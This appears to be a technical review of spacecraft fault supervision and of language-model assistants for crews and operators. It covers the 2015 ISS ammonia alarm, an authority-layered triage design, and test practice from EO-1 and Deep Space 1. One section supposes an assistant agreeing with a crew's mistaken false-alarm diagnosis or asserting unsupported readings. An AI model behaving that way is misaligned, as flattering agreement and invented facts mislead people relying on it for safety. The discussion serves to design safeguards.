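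On missions that return more telemetry, ground software can sort it after it arrives. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes Rounds, a program that NASA's Perseverance rover team has used since the flight to Mars. Engineers write rules for individual readings, event records (short messages that onboard software creates when something happens) and changes in operating state.

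Sorting anomalies by cause is harder to automate. *Detecting and Classifying Spacecraft Anomalies into Operational Categories Using Artificial Intelligence* (Qian, DeJong and colleagues, SpaceOps conference, 2025) describes a method that groups anomalies by root cause, effect on the mission, severity and the type of recovery they need. Operators revise these categories as they learn more, so the method uses a separate classifier for each and retrains only the classifiers whose categories have changed. A new kind of anomaly has no labelled examples, so an unsupervised detector has to find it until there are enough examples to train a classifier.

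Qian and colleagues tested the unsupervised stage with Hundman's detector on telemetry from NEOSSat, a Canadian space telescope. They ran it once without selecting channels and once with only the channels most relevant to each category.

| Category | Precision, no selection | Precision, selected channels | Recall, no selection | Recall, selected channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93% | 33.6% | 34% | 89% |
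| 2 | 0.41% | 0.66% | 23% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.09% | 40% | 71% |
| 4 | 0.60% | 2.4% | 39% | 61% |

Selecting channels raised recall in every category, but only the first category reached a precision high enough for a team to use. In the second, the detector still made about 150 false detections for each correct one.

The evidence for the handover between the two stages is weaker because it comes entirely from simulated predictions. Qian and colleagues assumed that the trained classifier's accuracy would rise from 40 to 90 percent, and their program received the correct answer after every step, whereas a ground team rarely gets answers so quickly. The method's developers describe it as part of their company's operations centre software, but they give no results from daily use.

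### When a correct command becomes harmful

Suppose the battery team decides to disconnect battery 2 as a precaution. According to the alert, battery 1 is healthy, and the team can reconnect battery 2 later. The decision is reasonable on the evidence, but the probe's condition changes before the command arrives.

| Time | On the probe | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May, 04:00 | Sends the alert about battery 2 | – |
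| 3 May, 13:00 | Battery 2 has cooled with heater B off | The alert arrives |
| 3 May, 16:00 | Battery 1 fails; software disconnects it and sends a report | The team is still diagnosing battery 2 |
| 3 May, 18:00 | Runs on battery 2 alone | The team sends the command to disconnect battery 2 |
| 4 May, 01:00 | Still runs on battery 2 | The report about battery 1 arrives |
| 4 May, 03:00 | The command disconnects the last working battery | The team can only wait |

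The team learns of its mistake two hours before the command reaches the probe, but a cancellation would take nine hours to arrive. If the probe loses power, it cannot receive a command to reconnect the battery, so a step that looked reversible would be permanent.

The data were 23 hours old when the command arrived, after 18 hours of signal travel and five hours of work on the ground. Working faster would not have helped, because even a command sent the moment the alert arrived would have reached the probe at 22:00, six hours after battery 1 failed.

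The team could have prevented the harm by sending a command with a condition for the probe to check, such as "disconnect battery 2 only if battery 1 is connected and its voltage is normal". The probe would have rejected this command at 03:00, and its report explaining why would have reached Earth at noon.

An expiry time protects against late delivery of a command. It would not have helped here on its own, because the command arrived when the team expected. But if a problem at the ground station held the command back for a day, an instruction to discard it after 05:00 on 4 May would stop it from taking effect on 5 May, when the data behind it would be 47 hours old.

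Preconditions can also block commands that the spacecraft needs. If a command has ten conditions and each has a 99 percent chance of being met, independently of the others, the spacecraft will reject the command about 10 percent of the time. Each rejection delays this team by at least another 18 hours. The conditions should cover only what would make the command dangerous, and the team needs a way to override any condition that depends on a broken sensor.

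Perseverance's onboard planner uses similar limits in routine work. It entered primary operations on 5 October 2023 (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*). Operators used to give each group of activities an exact start time. They now send a plan that can specify an activity's earliest and latest start, its cutoff time and the other activities it depends on (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*). The latest start works like an expiry time, and a rule that pictures must follow a drive works like a precondition.

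*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rover now enforces such constraints itself, a job that teams used to do on the ground. This shows that a working mission can use onboard conditions every day, but not how well they would protect against an outdated emergency command.

### Reconstructing what the software did

Step 4 is harder when the spacecraft can change its own schedule. With a fixed sequence, operators can compare events against one prediction. JPL (2025) reports that Perseverance's planner builds a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends much earlier or later than expected. Several schedules for the same day can therefore all be normal.

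Operators can combine four kinds of evidence to find out why software made a choice. The examples concern a hypothetical spacecraft that cancelled a planned picture.

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Event log | The planner cancelled picture 7 at 14:10 |
| Inputs at that moment | The battery was at 52 percent |
| Rejected options | Taking the picture would have left less than the required 45 percent |
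| Replay in a simulator | With the battery at 60 percent, the planner keeps the picture |

The replay must use the input values the software had at 14:10, even if engineers later corrected them. Engineers change one input at a time to see which of them affected the choice. Here the planner followed its rules, but the team still has to find out why the battery was low. Castano and colleagues warned in 2023 that onboard planning can hide a weakening part of the spacecraft by rescheduling activities around it.

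*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2022) describes tools for checking what a spacecraft reports, designed around an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Before sending a set of goals, the team would run thousands of simulations with different activity durations, power use and scientific events, and group similar outcomes. After the spacecraft reported back, operators would select the group closest to what had happened. They could then look for unpredicted event records, or predicted ones that were missing.

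The spacecraft may not be able to send every input, because engineering and science data share limited transmission time. Castano and colleagues propose filling the gaps with statistical inference. For example, a spacecraft might look for plumes on Triton ten times and find none. If scientists expect a plume to be visible on 30 percent of occasions, and a working detector would find 80 percent of those plumes, the chance of a negative result each time is 1 − (0.3 × 0.8), or 0.76. The chance that a working detector would find nothing in ten looks is 0.76<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 percent.

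If someone had set the detector's threshold so high that it found only 5 percent of plumes, the chance of ten negative results would be 86 percent. If the team had given this error a 5 percent probability beforehand, the ten negative results would raise it to 41 percent, which would justify requesting some of the original images. The 41 percent figure depends heavily on the expected number of plumes, which scientists may have overestimated.

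Perseverance's team has working versions of several of these tools. A dashboard shows how the rover's schedule changed through the day, and another program rewrites the original plan with the times activities actually ran. A third, Crosscheck, shows why an activity would not fit into the schedule prepared on the ground.

The team's simulator is based on modules of the rover's flight software and starts from real telemetry. Connell and colleagues note that it can still behave differently from the rover because it uses predicted temperatures and battery charge and may reschedule at different times. If a replay reproduces the rover's choice, it supports an explanation of that choice but does not prove it, since different inputs could have led to the same choice.

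Operators can also mistake normal behaviour for a fault. Hazelrig and colleagues say that about nine times out of ten, Perseverance's planner starts an activity as early as it is allowed to, even when this wastes energy. An engineer who expects the planner to save energy could spend hours investigating an ordinary early start. In 2023, Castano and colleagues recommended that teams add an "autonomy engineer" who knows both the onboard software and traditional operations and can explain such behaviour to the others.

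### Do explanations improve decisions?

Castano and colleagues tested their 2022 designs over three days with six people, four from flight projects at JPL and two from the research team. The participants planned observations of an unexpected plume, reviewed simulated outcomes and then analysed what the spacecraft had done. The researchers had added a camera reset, after which the spacecraft could image only the lower-priority of its earlier targets.

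The participants generally completed their tasks and found it useful to compare predictions with telemetry. One engineer said that switching between simulated outcomes could give a sense of the planner's choice before the full data arrived. Scientists also wanted detailed predictions sooner. They had first assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three desired observations, but later simulations showed a 2 percent chance that it could.

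This is evidence that operators found the information useful, but not that it improved their decisions. The study had no comparison group without the tools and did not score the participants' diagnoses. The tools were also mock-ups, which a researcher operated at the participants' request.

JPL also assessed the tools in a scenario with two rounds of planning and analysis. Castano and colleagues reported in 2023 that a multi-day simulation showed operators could "confidently interpret" the software's decisions. But operators can be confident in a wrong interpretation, especially if an explanation makes a poor decision sound reasonable. A test of decision quality would need to include cases where the software was wrong and count how often operators noticed, with and without explanations.

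By March 2025, Perseverance's team had not returned to fixed sequences for normal planning, and it planned a single Martian day in less than six hours on average, an hour less than when the planner was introduced. The team could therefore work productively with the planner and its tools in real operations, but these results do not isolate the effect of the explanations.

### Keeping operators ready to step in

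In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the easier parts of a job leaves people with the hardest parts and fewer chances to practise. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but the same can happen to a team that receives messages from its spacecraft only when something goes wrong.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alert system removes the need to watch, but someone still has to notice if it stops working. One remedy is a short, scheduled inspection of raw data to answer a specific question, such as whether the battery charges more slowly than it did last month. The research supports keeping these inspections short, but it does not show how many faults they would find.

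People can rely too much on automation even when they are able to check it, as they did in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. One remedy is to have a second engineer review the evidence before seeing the software's diagnosis or the first engineer's conclusion. If each engineer misses 20 percent of wrong diagnoses, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4 percent. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, in which pairs performed strongly, gives this remedy some laboratory support.

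Perseverance's team also decided in advance when to stop using the planner. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the team would reconsider using it if planning a Martian day repeatedly took eight hours or more, and would probably go back to fixed sequences at the first sign of trouble with the rover's heating. A written rule makes it harder for a team to keep excusing problems with a system it has come to depend on.

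Loss of practice matters most when the automation is unavailable. Perseverance must still use fixed sequences in safe mode, so its operators need their older skills when something has already gone wrong. Hazelrig and colleagues do not report that those skills have declined, but the team now has fewer ordinary days to practice them.

Drills are the obvious remedy. Before SAPPHIRE's launch, its designers planned to heat, cool or disconnect parts of the satellite. Other operators would try to identify the fault without being told what had been done. This is more realistic than following a script, but Swartwout and Kitts describe it only as a plan and give no results. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so drills should include general diagnosis as well as known emergencies.

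In a recent account from a working control room, Hazelrig and colleagues say that the planner's unfamiliar failures can "shake the confidence of experienced operators", who cannot recognise or correct them as easily as a simple command error. To help operators build trust gradually, the team at first restricted how far the planner could move activities and which ones it could run at the same time. Operators also practised planning with time ranges and conditions before the rover began using them.

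Swartwout and Kitts worried that the stress of a sudden emergency after months of quiet could lead to poor judgement and errors. They proposed that the ground system automatically find the relevant contingency plans and engineering documents, but they did not test whether this would help.

Another remedy is to reduce the team's other work. In the simulated chemical plant that Schuler describes, a heavier workload made people ignore alerts they could have checked. The New Horizons team reduced its workload before the Pluto flyby by giving up some early observations. The flyby went ahead on time, although a single case cannot show how much that decision contributed.

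## Conversational assistants for crews and operators

A team diagnosing a fault has to search telemetry, procedures and old anomaly reports, often under time pressure. Conversational assistants, programs that people question in ordinary speech or text, could do some of that searching. Many recent designs use a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to produce likely wording. On a flight near Mars, an assistant might also provide some of the help that station crews now get from the ground within seconds.

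### Four jobs for an assistant

An assistant may announce an alarm that another system raised, explain it, propose a diagnosis or carry out a procedure. The table gives an example of each job, using an invented fault in a cabin fan.

| Job | Example | Possible harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | "Fan 2 is running slowly" | The crew goes to the wrong fan |
| Explain | "The alarm sounds when the speed stays low for 10 seconds" | The crew misunderstands what the alarm measures |
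| Diagnose | "A clogged filter is the likeliest cause" | The crew replaces a working part |
| Carry out | Switch fan 2 off and fan 3 on | The cabin loses its airflow |

An assistant may do one of these jobs well and another badly, so a mission should test and authorise each one separately.

A spoken warning is only as reliable as the detector behind it. The hypothetical health software in the first section raised 40 alerts, of which 16 were real, and missed four faults. If an assistant read those alerts aloud, still only 16 would be real, and the four missed faults would still go unreported. Fluent speech can make matters worse, because an alert with a 5 percent chance of being real may sound as certain as one with a 90 percent chance. An assistant can improve on the detector only by using evidence the detector did not use, such as a reading from a second sensor or a smell that a crew member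 noticed.

### The ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

The International Space Station's ammonia alarm would have been a hard case for any assistant, because the evidence conflicted during the day.

To cool the station, water collects heat inside the cabin and passes it to ammonia outside through a heat exchanger that keeps the two fluids apart. If the exchanger breaks, ammonia can enter the water loop and then the cabin. NASA (2018), in its book on operating the station, warns that even small quantities of this grade of ammonia can kill people.

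Each water loop has an accumulator, a small tank that absorbs changes in the volume of fluid. A sudden rise in the tank's contents means another fluid has entered the loop, and ammonia is the only fluid that could. On 14 January the accumulator reading for a loop in the Node 2 module jumped 15 percent, to 55 percent, and the loop's pressure rose by about 5 kilopascals. *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015) reports these figures from the anomaly team's notes. The readings triggered a toxic-atmosphere alarm, and software turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules to stop any ammonia from spreading.

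Two seconds after the alarm, three circuit cards in the data-handling unit that supplied the accumulator reading failed their self-test. In hindsight, this was a strong clue that the unit was at fault, but it also cut off the reading that controllers most needed.

The crew put on oxygen masks, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and closed the hatch. A few minutes later, controllers in Houston had found no confirming signs of a leak and declared the alarm false, so the crew went back. Samantha Cristoforetti, one of the six people on board, wrote in a log published by the European Space Agency (ESA) that Houston ordered the crew out again while they were putting away the emergency equipment. The cabin pressure had risen slightly, and controllers could no longer rule out a real leak.

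The crew tested the air in the Russian segment and found no ammonia. Controllers stopped the pump in the suspect ammonia loop, bypassed the heat exchanger and lowered the loop's pressure by releasing nitrogen. They did not release the ammonia itself, a step that Cristoforetti wrote would have crippled the station for a long time. Without that loop, much of the station's equipment would overheat, so control centres in several countries had to work out what to switch off.

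Controllers then restarted the water loop's pump to see the loop's pressure, and switched the data-handling unit off and on. The unit began reporting again, and the accumulator reading was normal. According to Harding, the ground teams attributed the rise in cabin pressure to the response itself, mainly the stopped ventilation. They could not check the air in the US segment remotely, because the only instrument there that could measure ammonia was not plugged in and the crew were on the other side of the hatch.

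Crew members wearing masks entered the US segment at about 2:06 p.m. Central time and tested the air, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) for that day. They found no ammonia. The alarm had sounded at 2:49 a.m. according to the NASA book, but at 3:58 a.m. according to the daily summary.

### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

Controllers suspected a false alarm within minutes and turned out to be right, but they still had good reason to keep the crew isolated. Even if they had estimated the chance of a real leak at only 5 percent, going back at once would have risked exposing six people to a gas that could kill them, while waiting meant losing a day's work.

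The protective response disrupted operations. Half the power loads in three modules were still off the next day, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) for 15 January. Boucher (2015) reported in *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 19 January 2015* that ground teams finished restoring the cooling loop over the following weekend. Cristoforetti wrote that an alarm one day earlier would have ruined a biology experiment. Such setbacks are recoverable, since people can repeat an experiment and restart a cooling loop.

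Repeated false alarms make it harder to act on this reasoning. A NASA spokesman told Kramer (2015), in *Astronauts find no leak in US module of space station*, that the 2015 alarm was the third false ammonia alarm to force a crew out of the US segment. A crew that remembers three false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm, even though a real leak would be just as dangerous.

Harding explains that in a slow leak, ammonia might not reach measurable levels in the cabin for up to a day. An early air test alone could not have ruled out a leak, so the team also needed the accumulator reading.

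The rise in cabin pressure could have misled an assistant. If an assistant starts with a 5 percent estimate for the chance of a leak and is set to treat a pressure rise as ten times as likely with a leak as without one, the rise increases its estimate to 34 percent. If it also accounts for the stopped fans, which could raise the pressure too, a rise is about equally likely with or without a leak, and the estimate stays at 5 percent. An assistant therefore needs information about what the protective software has done, because that software's response can produce new symptoms.

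### Reworking the alarm for a flight to Mars

A crew at Mars when the planet is farthest from Earth would have waited at least 44 minutes for Houston's first opinion, which Houston soon withdrew. In 2026, Lopez-Francos and colleagues proposed a design that would let a crew on the way to Mars investigate a similar alarm themselves. A language model coordinates the work, but separate programs hold most of the authority.

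| Part of the system | Job |
|---|---|
| Coordinator, which uses the language model | Talks with the crew and proposes what to find out next |
| Diagnostic service | Ranks the possible causes |
| Evidence service | Checks the source, age and quality of each result |
| State manager | Keeps the official record of causes, evidence and decisions |
| Authority layer | Checks whether the system may carry out a request and whether the crew must approve it |
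| Inspection robot | Takes specified measurements at a specified place, within a time limit |

When the alarm sounds, software shuts off ventilation, which it is pre-authorised to do. The assistant tells the crew to move to a safe area and asks them to confirm that everyone is clear. The diagnostic service then ranks the possible explanations: a real leak, a false reading, or another fault in the cooling system.

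The assistant then looks for evidence that would distinguish between these explanations. It asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noise before leaving. A small flying robot that was already in the closed module goes to the heat exchanger, takes pictures and measures ammonia. In the scenario, the crew noticed nothing, the robot detects no ammonia, and separate diagnostics show an inconsistent state in the data-handling unit, so a false reading becomes the leading hypothesis.

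Lopez-Francos and colleagues rank the hypotheses without giving probabilities. The invented figures below show how such a ranking could change. The starting probabilities are 30 percent for a leak, 60 percent for a false reading and 10 percent for another cooling fault. The three pieces of evidence are assumed to be independent under each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Chance of it if there is a leak | If the reading is false | If there is another cooling fault | Probability of a leak afterwards |
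|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew noticed nothing | 50% | 100% | 100% | 17.6% |
| Robot detects no ammonia | 20% | 100% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Data unit is inconsistent | 5% | 80% | 5% | 0.3% |

The final probability of a false reading is 98.7 percent, but this result depends on someone having included a false reading in the list of hypotheses. According to NASA's book, engineers had not considered the failure behind the 2015 alarm credible, so a list of recognised failures might well have left it out. With only the other two hypotheses, the same evidence would give a 77 percent probability of another cooling fault and a 23 percent probability of a leak, and the software would favour a wrong explanation with some confidence. The 2026 scenario includes the right answer from the start because its designers knew how the real event had ended. A safer list would include "none of these", although it is hard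 to estimate how likely an unknown cause would be to produce any given piece of evidence.

### Evidence records and crew approval

Each item of evidence in the design has a record of its source, type, time, location and quality, with a link to the original data. The record also distinguishes three cases that a conversation could easily confuse. If a robot takes a measurement and finds no ammonia, that is a negative result for one place at one time. If the robot runs out of time before measuring, that is a failed attempt. If nobody has sent a robot, the evidence is missing. "No ammonia detected" could describe all three, but only the negative result is evidence against a leak. The unplugged air monitor in 2015 would have counted as missing evidence.

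Lopez-Francos and colleagues also separate actions that gather information from operational actions, which change the vehicle or commit the crew to a serious response. The coordinator can choose information-gathering actions from a fixed catalogue. Operational actions need the crew's approval, except for protective steps that people approved in advance.

Some actions both change the station and reveal more about its condition. In 2015 controllers restarted a pump to see the loop's pressure and reset the data unit to recover its readings. The 2026 design treats the reset as an operational action. The system retrieves a validated procedure and asks the crew for permission. A fixed program then carries out the steps, so the language model cannot substitute a different reset.

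Approval in conversation can be ambiguous. If an assistant has suggested resetting a data unit and restarting a pump, "yes, go ahead" could mean either or both. A clearer request would cover one action and state the equipment, the expected effect and how to reverse it. Like a command from Earth, it should also have an expiry time. In the 2026 design, the crew can accept, change, decline or postpone a proposal, and the system records the decision for people on Earth to review later.

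After the reset, the false reading disappears, but the design does not allow the assistant to declare the module safe without an independent measurement of the cabin air and confirmation from the crew. The measurement matters because resetting a data unit could clear an alarm without removing any ammonia.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype with a small robot that spoke with the crew and a mobile robot that drove to a mock-up of the equipment rack. The language models ran on a local computer, and the spacecraft telemetry and ammonia reading were simulated. In the run they describe, the whole sequence worked from alarm to recovery, which demonstrated that the parts could work together. They state that it did not demonstrate better diagnosis or human performance, which they leave to future experiments. They also have yet to test the system with delayed, missing or conflicting evidence,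 which the real crew and controllers faced in 2015.

### Experiments with Daphne

Researchers at Texas A&M University have measured how well people perform when using another assistant, Daphne-AT. According to Texas A&M Engineering, it combines logical rules with methods that learn from data to help astronauts resolve spacecraft anomalies.

In a laboratory experiment, 12 participants detected, diagnosed and resolved simulated anomalies. Each person took part in two sessions of similar difficulty, with five anomalies in each, and had the assistant in only one. The researchers counted how many anomalies participants resolved correctly and measured the total time they took. Participants rated their own workload and their situational awareness, meaning how well they understood what was going on.

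| Measure | Result with Daphne-AT |
|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved correctly | More |
| Total time | Less |
| Workload | Significantly lower |
| Overall situational awareness | No significant change |
| Demand on attention, and understanding | Both improved |

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022) reports average workload ratings of 45.53 with the assistant and 65.97 without it, a fall of 31 percent. If the assistant had no effect, there would be a 0.2 percent chance of a difference at least this large. More than 70 percent of participants considered the assistant reliable and trustworthy.

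This study is better evidence than a demonstration because the same people worked with and without the assistant, and the researchers scored their answers. It supports giving crews diagnostic help, but it does not show that conversation is the best way to provide it. An ordinary screen with the same diagnoses might have helped as much. An experiment would have to compare the assistant with such a screen to measure the value of conversation itself.

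The ratings of trust are also hard to interpret. Trust is useful when it matches the quality of the advice, and people may rate an assistant highly even if they would follow its bad advice. Selva (2022), in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, planned two further experiments on how performance and trust change when the assistant explains itself or takes the initiative in a conversation. Texas A&M Engineering acknowledges that Daphne-AT might not be ready for a flight to Mars yet.

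### METIS and the Columbus control centre

METIS, the Mars Exploration Telemetry-driven Information System, is meant to cover a wider range of work than Daphne-AT. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing it at the control centre for Columbus, the station's European laboratory. *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (2024) describes four METIS programs, called agents. One monitors the spacecraft, the second evaluates anomalies and suggests actions, the third reviews and changes procedures, and the fourth helps prepare and carry out commands.

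METIS draws on procedures, past telemetry and documented anomalies from Columbus. In a July 2026 statement that Silicon Saxony republished, DLR stressed that METIS does not simply "take over control". The developers had tested some components on real Columbus data by 2024, but the complete system was still under development in July 2026.

Tests of separate components cannot show how well the four agents would work together. If each agent did its part correctly in 95 percent of cases, independently of the others, all four would do so in 81 percent. The real figure could be higher if one agent corrected another's mistakes. It could be lower if one agent's mistake misled the rest, as when a planning agent writes a good procedure for the wrong fault.

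### SpaceHMchat and satellite power systems

In *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era*, Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe SpaceHMchat, an assistant for ground operators who may have to look after thousands of satellites. They designed it to let junior staff handle routine power faults by asking it questions, while senior experts deal with difficult cases. They rule out full autonomy and keep people in control.

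The test data for SpaceHMchat came from a ground platform that reproduces a satellite's power system and can introduce faults deliberately. The data cover 17 types of fault and more than 700,000 points in time. SpaceHMchat handles four tasks, and each of its main results measures something different.

| Task | How SpaceHMchat does it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise what the satellite is doing | Follows a decision tree that people wrote | 100% of conclusions correct |
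| Detect an anomaly | Calls a separate detection program | Over 99% of calls succeeded |
| Locate the fault | Uses a model trained on past faults | Over 90% precision |
| Plan maintenance | Searches manuals and earlier reports | Search took less than 3 minutes |

The 100 percent result is for following rules such as "if the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt, the satellite is in sunlight". Di and colleagues recommend that people write these rules, because language models cannot yet reliably extract them from design documents. The test therefore measured how well the model applied clear instructions, which ordinary software could also apply.

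The figure of over 99 percent measures how often the language model successfully started the detection tools, not how many anomalies those tools found. If the model calls the right detector 99 percent of the time and that detector finds 80 percent of anomalies, the operator will hear about only 79 percent of them.

Fault location is the hardest of the tasks to do with fixed rules, and precision of over 90 percent on known faults is promising. The search time measures only speed, not whether the search found the right manual or the operator made the right repair. The platform also could not reproduce every way a satellite might age or fail in orbit.

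### Demonstrations in flight

CIMON, a voice assistant that went to the space station in 2018, could hold simple conversations and help with experiments. It showed that a crew could talk to an assistant in orbit, but not that the assistant could support anomaly diagnosis. *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson, 2025) points out that CIMON could not work without a connection to Earth. Near Mars, that dependence would have made it useless in an emergency.

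In July 2025 the astronaut Jonny Kim used Neal AI, a chatbot from DLR, while controlling robots on Earth from the station. The session included a staged failure of one robot, according to DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025). This demonstration was more demanding, but it tested work with robots, not the diagnosis of faults on the station.

An older experiment without a chatbot came closer to anomaly support in flight. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how station crews used onboard planning and fault-management software to look after a water-quality analyser and a set of non-critical laptops. They used it 22 times over seven months, on real equipment that nobody's life depended on.

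### Errors in diagnosis and their safeguards

In 2025 Bensch and colleagues reported interviews with three astronauts and 12 other spaceflight specialists, all of whom had used conversational software. Many doubted that assistants were ready for spaceflight, and mentioned slow replies, unexpected behaviour and inaccurate answers. One instructor wanted assistants to begin in a supporting role instead of in spacewalks or Moon exploration. Such interviews can identify the errors that worry experienced people but can't measure how often they occur. Few error rates have been published for space assistants, so the calculations below combine the available results with invented figures.

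#### Invented facts

A language model can produce a plausible statement that none of its sources supports. During an ammonia alarm, it might report that the cabin air monitor reads zero when nobody has plugged the monitor in. One safeguard is to require every statement about the vehicle to link to a stored record, and to have ordinary software block statements that don't. The prototype by Lopez-Francos and colleagues does something similar with pictures, keeping the original image as the main evidence and storing the model's description separately.

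A link shows only that a record exists. The record may not support the sentence that cites it, and checking that takes a person or another program that can also make mistakes. The record itself may be wrong, as the accumulator reading was in 2015.

#### False confidence

A model can write "95 percent likely" without having calculated anything. Precision measured in tests, such as SpaceHMchat's 90 percent or more for locating faults, is a better basis for stating confidence, but it may not hold in orbit if new types of fault occur. If one in five faults in orbit is of a type absent from the training data, and the model always names a type it knows, its overall precision falls to 72 percent even if it keeps 90 percent precision on familiar faults. Its answers would still sound just as confident.

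The 2026 triage design takes the ranking of causes from the diagnostic service and does not let the language model assign its own confidence. This prevents the model from inflating a probability, but it cannot correct overconfidence in the diagnostic service. A mission could also let the software answer "unfamiliar fault", but it would then have to set a threshold for that answer, trading off false alerts against misses.

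#### Agreement with a mistaken diagnosis

Language models tend to agree with what a user has said. After Houston's first call in 2015, a crew member might have asked an assistant, "This is a false alarm, so we can restart the fans, right?" An assistant that agreed would have added no evidence, but the crew might have taken its answer as a second opinion.

To keep the crew's opinion from swaying its diagnosis, the system can rank the possible causes before the crew shares its theory, and change the ranking only when new evidence arrives. It can record "no smell of ammonia" as an observation and "false alarm" as an interpretation. Another check is to give the model the same evidence in a new conversation without the user's opinion. If the answer changes, the opinion probably influenced the first answer.

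These checks can also shut out useful knowledge. An astronaut who suspects a data unit may remember that it behaved strangely last month but not think to mention it. The assistant should therefore ask for the reason behind a theory before setting it aside. The same model may also repeat its mistake in the fresh conversation.

#### Outdated procedures

A repair can make a previously correct procedure dangerous. For example, if the crew replaces a valve and connects the new one to a different switch, an assistant that learned the old procedure from its training data may still give the old switch number.

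*AI Assistants for Spaceflight Procedures* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) proposes CORE, an assistant designed to look up procedures in an onboard knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. Engineers can update the database without retraining the language model. Looking up an exact procedure number is also safer than searching for similar wording, since an old version and its replacement may differ by only one digit.

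A procedure that the assistant looks up can be no more current than the database. During solar conjunction, a crew near Mars might receive no updates for two or three weeks, and changes that the crew makes on board may not reach the database at all. The assistant should show the procedure's version and date. It should also compare the equipment listed in the procedure with what is installed, though this works only if someone has recorded any repairs.

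#### Misheard speech

An engineer in the 2025 interviews called the performance of earlier voice systems "consistently terrible". Emergencies make speech recognition even harder, because alarms are sounding and the crew may be wearing masks, as they were in 2015.

Even a small error rate adds up over a procedure. If an assistant understands each spoken instruction correctly 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only 60 percent of the time. If it repeats each instruction and waits for confirmation, and the crew catch 90 percent of the errors, the chance of getting all ten right rises to 95 percent.

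Lopez-Francos and colleagues use this kind of readback for crew reports and keep the original words beside the software's interpretation. But readback takes time, and people under stress may confirm what they expected to hear. "Close valve 15" and "close valve 50" sound much alike, both in the original command and in the readback. For commands that could do serious harm, the crew could confirm the valve number on a screen or press a physical switch, if they can reach one from where they are sheltering.

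## Testing the alerts and the supervision

A crew member who confirms a valve number on a screen still depends on the alert, the diagnosis and the procedure being right. A mission can test all three before relying on them. It also needs to test the people, because even a detector that finds every fault is of little use if the team decides too late.

### Six stages of testing

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
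|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | False alerts and misses on past telemetry | Faults that have never occurred, and the effects of the software's own actions |
| Inserted faults | Whether the software detects the faults that testers chose | Faults nobody thought of |
| Hardware tests | Problems with timing, memory and processor load | Parts missing from the test equipment, and wear in space |
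| Operation without authority alongside the existing system | False alerts in real conditions, and disagreements with the existing system | What happens when the software acts or people depend on it |
| Limited use | The effects of real actions and real responses | Rare faults, and activities that remain off limits |
| Review after each software or mission change | Errors that the change introduced | Gradual changes that nobody recorded |

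The onboard software of NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, which looked for eruptions and floods, went through several of these stages. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team gave the software past requests for images and compared its commands with those the ground team had sent. If the software put two commands in a different order from the ground team, its model of the satellite might lack a constraint. The team also replayed recorded telemetry, which gave the software the real effects of the ground team's commands but could not show how the satellite would have reacted to different ones.

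Simulated tests can explore other commands and conditions, but not all of them. Testing every combination of just two values for each of the software's 36 parameters would have taken more than 68 billion runs of a few hours each. *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* likewise says that testing every path is infeasible, and recommends testing scenarios and validating the software's models instead. The Earth Observing-1 team started from one ordinary scenario and varied it at random, sometimes favouring extreme values. The simulator also changed readings without warning in some runs.

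A separate program checked the planning software's commands for safety violations. Its developers wrote it without knowing the planning software's models, so it was unlikely to repeat a mistake in them. But its rules came from the same safety review as those models, so both programs could have missed a hazard that the reviewers overlooked.

Most tests ran faster than real time on ordinary computers, which let the team simulate six years of operation in six months. Timing differed on those machines, so the team repeated tests on slower equipment closer to the satellite's own. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) reports that even this equipment had no radio transceiver, and the simulation held the transceiver's voltage and current at their "on" values. The software had a rule that these values must be correct before it switched the transceiver on. In orbit they became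 correct only after the transceiver was on, so in July 2004 the software did not start a scheduled download and operators started it by hand. Simulating more years would not have revealed the error, because every run would have used the same wrong values.

Lin and Logsdon (2026) warn in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy* that evidence about a model does not automatically apply to the whole autonomous system.

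The team gave the software authority in steps. The team first ran cloud detection on board in March 2003, two months before checking the path the software would use to send commands. The software first made an observation on its own in January 2004 and first reacted to its own analysis in April. A full trial without authority would also record every alert the new software would have raised and compare those alerts with the existing system's reports.

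Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies that occurred even in limited use. In two of them, the software reported a failure that had not happened. In one, an error in the timekeeping code made a successful processing step look like a failure. In the other, a busy processor delayed confirmation that an instrument cover had closed, so the software sent the command again. They recommend checking more than one piece of data before declaring a failure.

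### An error that 3,000 runs missed

In May 1999, software called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes a developer who said the team had run the software about 3,000 times on Earth. Less than a day into the flight test, the software failed to turn off the ion engine because two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

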